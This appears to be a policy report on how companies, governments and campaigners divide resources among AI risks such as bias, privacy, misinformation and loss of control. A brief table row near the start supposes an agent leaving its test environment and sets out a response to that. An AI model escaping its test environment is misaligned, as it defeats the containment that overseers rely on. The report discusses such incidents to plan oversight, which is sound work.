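| Tests cannot rule out a new dangerous ability | Pay for matching safeguards before training continues | Outside testers fail to get past them |
| An agent leaves its test environment, even harmlessly | Stop similar runs and look for the same fault elsewhere | Staff fix the fault, and a replay raises an alert |
| A similar company reports an incident | Search the company's own records within a week | The search covers suppliers and outside testers |
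| A supplier changes its model | Repeat the tests for bias, privacy and robustness | Results are at least as good as before |

The second trigger would have applied to OpenAI in May, two months before the break-in. The third would cost little, since Anthropic found its incidents by searching records it already had.

### Signs that a budget is failing

A budget can look generous and still fail to protect people. Some warning signs appear before a serious loss:

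- **Paid-for safeguards do not cover every system.** Anthropic first released models with filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.
- **Warnings arrive faster than staff can handle them.** In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.
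- **The company learns about its own failures from other people.** This suggests that it spends too little on detection, whatever it spends on prevention.
- **A risk leaves the list while its measured level is rising.** There may be a good reason, but the company should publish it and say who will now pay for the work.
- **The reserve goes to the same problem every year.** That problem needs its own line in the main budget.

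A year without incidents could mean that the safeguards work or that nobody is noticing the failures. The bank can find out by planting a few faults, such as fake customer records that the chatbot should never reveal, and counting how many its staff detect. If they find two out of ten, the bank should spend its next dollar on detection.

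## How governments choose which risks to cover

Governments divide resources among AI risks partly by deciding what each agency may work on. If a minister tells an agency not to work on bias, the agency devotes no resources to it, however much harm bias does. Unlike the managers of the hypothetical public fund, the agency can't start funding work on bias when returns on other risks fall. Excluding bias from one agency's work may still be sensible if another body covers it and has the money and powers to do so.

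### Britain: from safety to security

Rishi Sunak, prime minister when Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, said it would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Misinformation, which this report groups with fraud, was not on the list.

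Ministers presented the change as both a new focus and a continuation of existing work. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". In the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), he wrote that the change matched what the public expected of the institute. If the institute had never done much work on bias, the decision moved little money. But it ruled out future work on bias, which Sunak's description would have allowed.

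Critics objected when the institute dropped its focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was "deeply concerned" (The Independent, *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the rebranding "disappointing" (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards*, 2025).

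There is a reasonable case for specialising, because testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes secret information and scientists with security clearance, while judging whether an employer has discriminated takes lawyers. But the institute has access to some models before release, which the equality regulator lacks. Excluding bias from the institute's remit means losing what it could learn about bias by breaking its test results down by group, which would take little extra work.

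An agency's remit is also only a rough guide to its work. Researchers from the institute helped run the large persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which are directly relevant to misinformation.

### Who covers bias in Britain now

Kyle told Parliament that his department handled bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance (ways of checking that systems are trustworthy) and a grant competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The competition offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023, or 0.4% of the £100 million that the institute's predecessor received that year. That comparison leaves out regulators' spending on bias, which nobody has published separately.

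Those regulators include the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, Computer Weekly reports. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the equality commission, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that resources were the greatest hurdle. The Information Commissioner's Office was more confident about its powers, telling the same committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. These answers suggest that work on bias may be shorter of money than work on privacy, though regulators have an interest in asking for bigger budgets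 and defending their own record.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, so some victims cannot get redress. It also objected that developers can pass liability to the firms that use their systems, although those firms are often less able to prevent the harm. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* adds that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block a dangerous one. Developers cooperate with the AI Security Institute voluntarily, and the institute has no statutory power.

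The committee called for an AI Bill and a single independent regulator. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and every company in the supply chain would have to check for such risks. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, describes proposed bans on subliminal techniques, software that infers emotions, and misuse of biometric data. The committee would also ban very powerful systems that risk widespread serious harm, including by escaping human control. Its human-rights approach therefore covers longer-term dangers as well as discrimination and privacy.

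Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), lawyers at the firm Brabners, doubt in *AI & Human Rights* that one regulator could cover every sector. They argue that it might lack the specialist knowledge to understand both hospitals and legal services, and might impose the same approach on both. They also point out that an Act would take time to draft and so could not deal with immediate risks.

The government's reply was due by 14 November. On 1 December, campaigners protested in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that they still had not seen one. According to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the published reply doesn't commit to an AI Bill, a statutory oversight body or legal powers for the institute. The government will keep the existing framework under review.

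A second committee approached the same agency with different concerns. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's oversight of AI. Most relate to the most capable models. For example, the government has no legal right to examine a model before release, and developers have no general duty to report incidents. Both committees consider voluntary access too weak, but a bill could fix that without helping rejected job applicants. One witness told Parliament that the government had described the scope of its promised bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

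The UK government's recent announcements favour security and control. Around the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Bias and privacy do not appear in the announcement. It followed a cyberattack on the benefits department, so it may not reflect government policy as a whole, but the new funding means that the risks left out miss out on more money.

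### The United States: federal deletions and state additions

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, told the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the NIST risk framework. The stated aim was to protect free speech and keep ideological bias out of government-approved AI. The plan also called for investment in interpretability, control and robustness, which the AI Forge programme now funds.

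NIST's framework is voluntary, so deleting a word from it removes no legal duty. The plan also did not tell NIST to stop considering bias altogether. The 2023 framework lists "fair, with harmful bias managed" as a feature of a trustworthy system, and NIST could keep that while removing the passages on diversity. The framework still influences what companies do, partly because some laws rely on it. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence if they substantially follow NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognised standard. If NIST drops a topic, companies could therefore stop checking for it when they try to qualify for that defence.

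In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He asked it to develop voluntary standards, test models for demonstrable national-security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in other countries' models. Discrimination and privacy were not among its priorities.

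The center has returned to testing for misinformation, but for reasons of national security. An evaluation it published in September 2025 found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A search of the center's budget for "misinformation" would miss this work.

Federal discrimination law remains in force, so job seekers can still sue, as Derek Mobley sued Workday. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group. Most bias in hiring software is disparate impact, because few developers set out to exclude anyone. Without federal investigators, victims have to find the evidence and pay for the case themselves.

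Several states have taken up categories that federal agencies set aside:

- **Illinois:** Since January 2026, employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers or applicants, or use postcodes as a stand-in for race.
- **Texas:** Its January 2026 law bans AI systems that someone develops or uses with the intention of discriminating unlawfully. Unequal results alone do not prove that intention.
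- **California:** One law requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents from January 2026. Another, due to start that August, requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to mark their output and offer a detection tool.

The wording of these laws matters as much as the category they cover. Suppose screening software unintentionally advances women at 70% of the rate for men. An Illinois employer using it could be breaking the law, but a Texas employer would break the new Texas law only if someone proved intent. Older employment laws would still apply in Texas. A table that recorded only whether each state's law covers bias would miss this difference.

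State coverage is also less secure than a federal law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A foundation that reduces its work on bias because states have taken it up should have a plan in case a court strikes down one of those laws.

### Europe: rights in one part of the law, catastrophes in another

The EU's AI Act deals with discrimination mainly through its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers of systems for these uses must examine their training data for bias and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The main law covering privacy is the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies whether or not a company uses AI.

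A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

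Early drafts of the code included large-scale discrimination among the main risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it and other risks to fundamental rights to a secondary list that developers could choose to consider. Civil-society groups and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested, and Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process. The critics argued that the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly includes harm to fundamental rights, and that the experts drafting the code had no authority to make optional any part of a scope that Parliament and the member states had settled.

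Supporters of the shorter list can point out that the same definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one, and the harm depends on whether someone uses it to choose tenants or to write poems. On this view, the rules on high-risk uses are a better place to address discrimination, and a code that covers everything would distract developers from dangers that only they can test for.

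Ren and colleagues found weak or negative links between capability and scores on bias tests, which partly supports this view because it suggests that bias isn't confined to the most advanced models. But hundreds of hiring products may be built on one capable model. If that model treats one group worse, all of those products can do the same, and correcting the model once may cost less than making each customer find the fault. The supporters' argument shows that discrimination happens in many kinds of system, but this doesn't mean that checking the most widely used models would be a waste.

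The final code was a compromise. Signatories must look for risks beyond the four it names, and the code lists discrimination and loss of privacy as examples to consider. If a developer concludes that neither is systemic for its model, it may give them only an initial look, but it must still thoroughly assess named risks such as hacking.

The July 2026 amendment weakened the case for this division. It postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Supporters of the short list had relied on the high-risk rules to deal with discrimination, but those rules will now apply to hiring and credit scoring from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers for breaking them was due to begin in August 2026.

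In the earlier invented example, a screening product's extra rejections cost one group $5 million a year. If the duties would have removed half that bias, the delay would cost the group about $3.3 million for this one product. The true loss could be smaller, because equality law already forbids some of these rejections. The delay also affects longer-term problems, since the same high-risk rules contain the duties on robustness and cybersecurity, so it does not simply put future harms ahead of present ones.

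### China: rules for human-like companions

In July 2026 China began applying rules to AI services that imitate a human personality, such as virtual companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025 that required providers to tell users they are talking to a machine, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user threatens suicide. The draft also required providers to get separate consent to train models on users' conversations.

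The last of these duties concerns privacy, while the others mostly deal with emotional dependence, one of the harms outside the six categories. China's choice is a useful check on a budget-holder's list, because a problem can be subject to binding rules in one country and have no budget line in another.

The draft also prohibited services from spreading rumours or content that endangers national security. China's 2023 rules on generative AI use similar language, requiring providers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy but also to uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, providers have also had to label synthetic content. China has some of the broadest binding duties on misinformation, but the same rules can suppress true statements that the government dislikes, so broader coverage of misinformation does not necessarily reduce harm.

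### Coverage compared

The table shows the main form of coverage in each jurisdiction. It includes general laws that apply to AI as well as AI-specific ones, but excludes rules for single products, such as cars and medical devices. "Nothing found" means that no general duty or programme turned up, though one may exist.

| Category | United Kingdom | US federal | US states | European Union | China |
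|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Binding duty; small research fund | Binding duty, with less enforcement | Binding duty in some states | Binding duty; more from December 2027 | Binding duty |
| Misinformation and fraud | Binding duty for fraud | Binding duty for fraud | Binding duty to mark synthetic media (California) | Binding duty to label deepfakes | Binding duty, including on political content |
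| Privacy | Binding duty | Binding duty in some sectors, such as health | Binding duty in some states | Binding duty | Binding duty |
| Security | Funded research; binding duty for essential services | Funded research; voluntary guidance | Binding duty for the largest developers (California) | Binding duty for the most capable models; more from December 2027 | Binding duty |
| Robustness | Funded research | Funded research; voluntary guidance | Nothing found | Binding duty from December 2027 | Voluntary guidance |
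| Predictability | Funded research | Funded research | Binding duty to report some incidents (California) | Binding duty to assess loss of control in the most capable models | Voluntary guidance |

Governments tend to use law against present harms and research money against longer-term problems. Their attention to bias is therefore easy to miss in research budgets, as is their attention to robustness in statutes. This division makes some sense because a court can judge whether a landlord discriminated, but a legislature can't usefully require developers to meet a standard of predictability that nobody knows how to measure.

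A legal duty also needs people to enforce it, as New York City's experience with its hiring-software law showed. A budget that lists a binding duty should therefore also list the number of inspectors.

### Gaps between specialised agencies

British agencies can each do their job properly and still miss a harm, such as bias in a hiring agent built on a general-purpose model. No agency is responsible for using early access to the model to look for bias. The AI Security Institute may test the model if the developer agrees, but bias is outside its focus. The Information Commissioner's Office can examine how an employer handles applicants' data. The equality commission can act on discrimination, but it has no power to test the product before release, so the evidence usually comes from people the software has already rejected.

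Regulators can coordinate without merging. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain, the competition regulator worked with the privacy, financial and communications regulators through a joint forum. Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers, according to the Society for Computers & Law. But the equality commission is not a member, so the forum is least likely to help with bias.

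A single regulator would close some of these gaps, but its budget would still be limited. Its managers would have to divide inspectors among the same categories, and their choices would face less public argument than a minister's decision to narrow an agency's remit. They might also favour the harms that make the news.

A cheaper reform would require ministers who remove a risk from an agency's remit to name the body taking over, state how much money it will get, and show that it can examine the systems involved. In February 2025 British ministers named other programmes to cover bias, a grant competition and policy work on assurance, but neither has the institute's access to unreleased models.

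## Dividing public and political attention

Ministers and legislators choose which AI risks to address partly in response to what campaigners, journalists and voters worry about. Since 2023, many writers have claimed that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts from the harms AI does now. *Nature* made this claim in a 2023 editorial that, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks unconstructive. People who want more done about bias or privacy should oppose campaigns about catastrophe if the claim is true, but may turn away allies by doing so if it is false.

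### The distraction claim at its strongest

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms of large AI models into 14 categories. They describe a "visibility gap" between the harms people already suffer and the speculative dangers that dominate policy discussions. Their main examples are Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, which they think concentrated on technical safety and global catastrophe. They add that the communities most harmed by AI have the least say in how governments and companies manage it.

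The review shows that researchers have documented many present harms, but it does not measure how much attention those harms would have received if the summits had been about something else.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, makes a more careful version of the argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks deserve attention. But they object to ranking risks by an expected value that counts everyone who might ever live, because a violation of someone's rights can then never come first. They think work on present and future risks could be complementary, but not while this method dominates. They also think the focus on extinction suits AI companies, because a danger that may never arise has no near-term financial consequences for them.

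As evidence that this thinking attracts money and influence, Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also cite its fellowship programme, which in 2022 placed a fellow with US Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI policy.

These examples show that people worried about catastrophe gained resources and access. They would show distraction only if the money or the senators' time would otherwise have gone to present harms. The forums are weak evidence of such a shift because, of the nine held in 2023, one was about alignment and "doomsday scenarios", while others covered jobs, elections and privacy.

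### The claim as premises and a conclusion

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning in three steps:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
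2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearially eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm about extinction. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks.

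The paper's evidence on legislation is mostly about two politicians. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Both cases are evidence against the idea that politicians deal only with future risks, but neither shows how legislators divided their time. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks.

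Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second step, because attention isn't always zero-sum and worry about one AI risk can increase interest in others. But they accept that some trade-offs are likely. For example, someone worried about biased models might want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

Their other evidence is that public interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, judging by internet searches and continued funding for ethics organisations. Neither trend shows whether extinction warnings divert attention from present harms. Suppose a legislature holds ten hearings on AI, eight of them about present harms, and two years later holds 30, with 12 about present harms. The number about present harms has risen by half, while their share has fallen from 80% to 40%. Extinction warnings added four hearings about present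 harms if they persuaded legislators to hold the extra 20, but displaced 18 if legislators would otherwise have devoted all 30 to present harms.

### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

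Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks, present harms, or benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

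The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential-risk headlines differed from the control group's.

| Rating | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
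| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, about three would appear to be supported by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The fall of 0.42 points in the last row is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (P = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it and makes a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely among Americans. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, so the third can't rule out a different reaction in Britain.

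Participants in the third experiment also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. These results suggest that reading about extinction makes people worry more about extinction but no less about bias or misinformation.

Some readers have drawn a stronger conclusion from the experiments. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post, treats them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich.

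Her caution is justified. The first two experiments also asked participants to rank outcomes, but the main findings come from separate ratings, in which participants could give every risk the highest rating. Editors and committees have to choose among risks because front-page space and sitting days are limited. Reading five headlines in a survey is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that the experiments leave open what happens to news agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

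It is hard to tell whether work on catastrophic risk draws funding away from bias or privacy, because nobody knows how much money goes to either. A useful test would track individual donors. If a foundation cut its grants for bias research when it began funding work on catastrophe, that would be evidence of distraction, but cutting its grants for malaria nets instead would take nothing from people harmed by AI.

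### What newsrooms cover

Newspapers have written far more about present harms than about extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that each described one or more negative effects of AI.

| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
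| Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9% |
| — of which privacy | 13.6% |
| — of which discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Cognitive risks, such as overreliance | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in nearly twice as many articles as existential risk. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% compared with 6.8%).

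These shares are approximate. The language model GPT-4o labelled the articles. In a sample of 1,060 descriptions that people had also labelled, it put 14.6% in a clearly wrong category. Errors that frequent could greatly change the figure for a small category such as existential risk. Allaham and colleagues left out six categories that the model recognised poorly, including system and operational failures, so the study has no figure for the subject closest to robustness. They also could not download about three quarters of the articles they had selected, often because of paywalls.

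The study combines almost three years of coverage, so it can't show whether stories about extinction displaced others. Researchers could test this by counting articles about bias in the weeks before and after a prominent warning, such as the statement on extinction that many AI scientists and executives signed in May 2023. They would need to compare any change with the change in coverage of another technology, in case a war or an election reduced space for both.

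When one AI risk gets more coverage than another, people can easily conclude that it took attention away from the other. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. His resignation drew far more coverage than the break-in at Hugging Face, although the break-in had actually happened. But the break-in was already getting little coverage in July and August, so his warning can't have caused the lack of coverage. A more likely explanation is that hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people.

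### How few voters put AI first

Many people say they are worried about AI when a pollster asks about it directly, but far fewer mention it unprompted. In Gallup's polling as of autumn 2026, about half a percent of Americans named AI or advancing computer technology as the most important problem. That would be five people in a poll of 1,000, which is too few to show which AI risks they had in mind. Some were probably thinking of a data centre planned near their home.

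The different AI risks are therefore competing with each other for a very small share of voters' attention. If a fifth of that half a percent of voters whose main concern is AI were thinking of extinction, campaigners against present harms could raise their share from 0.4% to 0.5% of voters by winning over all of them. If AI instead became the main concern of 1% of voters and the proportions stayed the same, the campaigners' share would rise to 0.8%, a gain four times as large.

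Politicians still pass laws on subjects that few voters consider most important. They rely more on experts and organised groups when they do, so it matters whether people who study different AI risks work together.

### Two research fields that rarely engage

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how often AI ethics and AI safety researchers engage with each other's work. For ethics, they used all 1,775 papers published since 2018 at the field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection, for a total of 1,780 papers. The collection ends in July 2025.

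A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the papers and gave each two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions, and "integration" measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes. The model could not score 19 papers because their full text was unavailable.

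| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Coexistence means that researchers put the two fields' concerns side by side without examining their disagreements. Bridging means that they discuss the disagreements and look for problems to solve together. Confrontation means that they reject the other field's approach, for example by arguing that fear of future threats hides present harms. Open hostility is rare in research papers, though it may be common on social media, which the study did not cover.

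Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, which sounds worse than it is. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores show only that a paper doesn't discuss them. Someone who writes about noisy images, for example, may have no reason to mention employment discrimination.

The gap in robustness research is harder to justify. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack), compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. At that rate, about 12 bridging papers would have covered it. Training a model to resist attacks can protect some classes of image less than others, so researchers in both fields have reason to study it. Bridging papers concentrate instead on value alignment, the study of whose values a system should follow and how to train it to follow them.

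The count of 59 is uncertain. The researchers compared the model's scores on 272 papers with their own using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their scores if the reasons persuaded them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures no longer measure independent agreement.

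Of the papers the researchers checked, only 100 were randomly sampled from those the model had called disengaged. Even if the model had been right about all 100, its error rate on such papers could be as high as 3%. About 100 more papers might then belong in the other modes, in addition to the 163 found there. The choice of sources also matters, since the researchers left out "sociotechnical safety", a newer field that tries to combine the two.

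To look for common ground, they used another model to find themes in the 163 papers that were not disengaged, but didn't check its labels against independent ones. About three-quarters of the papers from each field questioned what safety tests and evaluations can prove. An ethics researcher may object that a benchmark doesn't measure the harm it is meant to measure, and a safety researcher may object that a tool for detecting lies is only detecting the word "not". The same research into better tests would help both.

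### A joint programme or separate ones

People can work together without agreeing about extinction, and a coalition that waited for its members to agree might never start. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, such as how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. They differed less in their values. New evidence could in principle narrow such disagreements, but Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which months of structured discussion between opposing experts brought little agreement.

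Some present harms may also make catastrophes more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI already does to society and politics can worsen other existential risks. Loi and colleagues describe a similar sequence, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, countries then fail to cooperate, and nobody can deal with the larger threats. People who fear extinction and critics of that focus could both support work to prevent the early steps. But neither paper estimates how much reducing bias or misinformation would lower the risk of catastrophe, so funders don't yet have grounds to count this as a large extra benefit.

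The case for a broad safety movement is that AI worsens existing dangers, such as pandemics and large cyberattacks, and that governments already spend too little on them. People can accept this case without believing that AI could end humanity. In 2019 an expert board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The board estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries, but governments did not prepare. A movement that campaigned for stronger hospitals, safer software and independent testing could attract people who think predictions of extinction are wrong. If it staked its credibility on those predictions, it could lose those people and make its better-supported warnings easier to dismiss.

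People who give catastrophic risk priority can reasonably reply that the pandemic warnings failed even though they were sober and well supported. The summer's break-ins attracted little notice, while one researcher's warning about extinction reached the front pages. A broad movement might also leave out the measures that matter most if the pessimists are right, such as limits on training more capable systems, because better hospitals and bias audits don't lead to those limits.

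Swoboda and colleagues also respond to a related argument, that society can prevent AI catastrophes by correcting ordinary human failings. They reply that someone has to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most, and that if a system much more capable than people did threaten humanity, there might be only one chance to respond correctly. These points justify having specialists who work on catastrophe full time, but they don't show that those specialists should campaign alone or that front-page attention leads to better laws.

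The most successful recent example of cooperation was the campaign against a proposed ten-year ban on US states enforcing most of their AI laws. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It threatened laws on biased hiring software and deepfakes as well as future laws on frontier models, so civil-rights groups, child-safety campaigners and organisations worried about catastrophe all opposed it. The Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. These groups weren't solely responsible for that result, because many state attorneys general and musicians had objected too.

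Groups with different concerns about AI can agree more easily on blocking a bill than on writing one. The opponents of the ban didn't have to decide whether bias or loss of control mattered more, since defeating it protected laws on both. Anyone drafting a new law has to list the risks it covers, and legislators can keep one group's risks and drop another's. The drafters of the EU's code for general-purpose models, for example, moved discrimination to a secondary list and kept loss of control among the main risks.

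Joint campaigns work best for measures that legislators can't easily split. A legal right for outside researchers to test models before release and protection for employees who report problems would both help people looking for bias and people looking for dangerous abilities. Rules on rejected job applicants and limits on training runs need separate campaigns because they involve different evidence, regulators and opponents. Before partners campaign for a law that covers both kinds of risk, they should agree on what each will do if the legislature offers only half of it.
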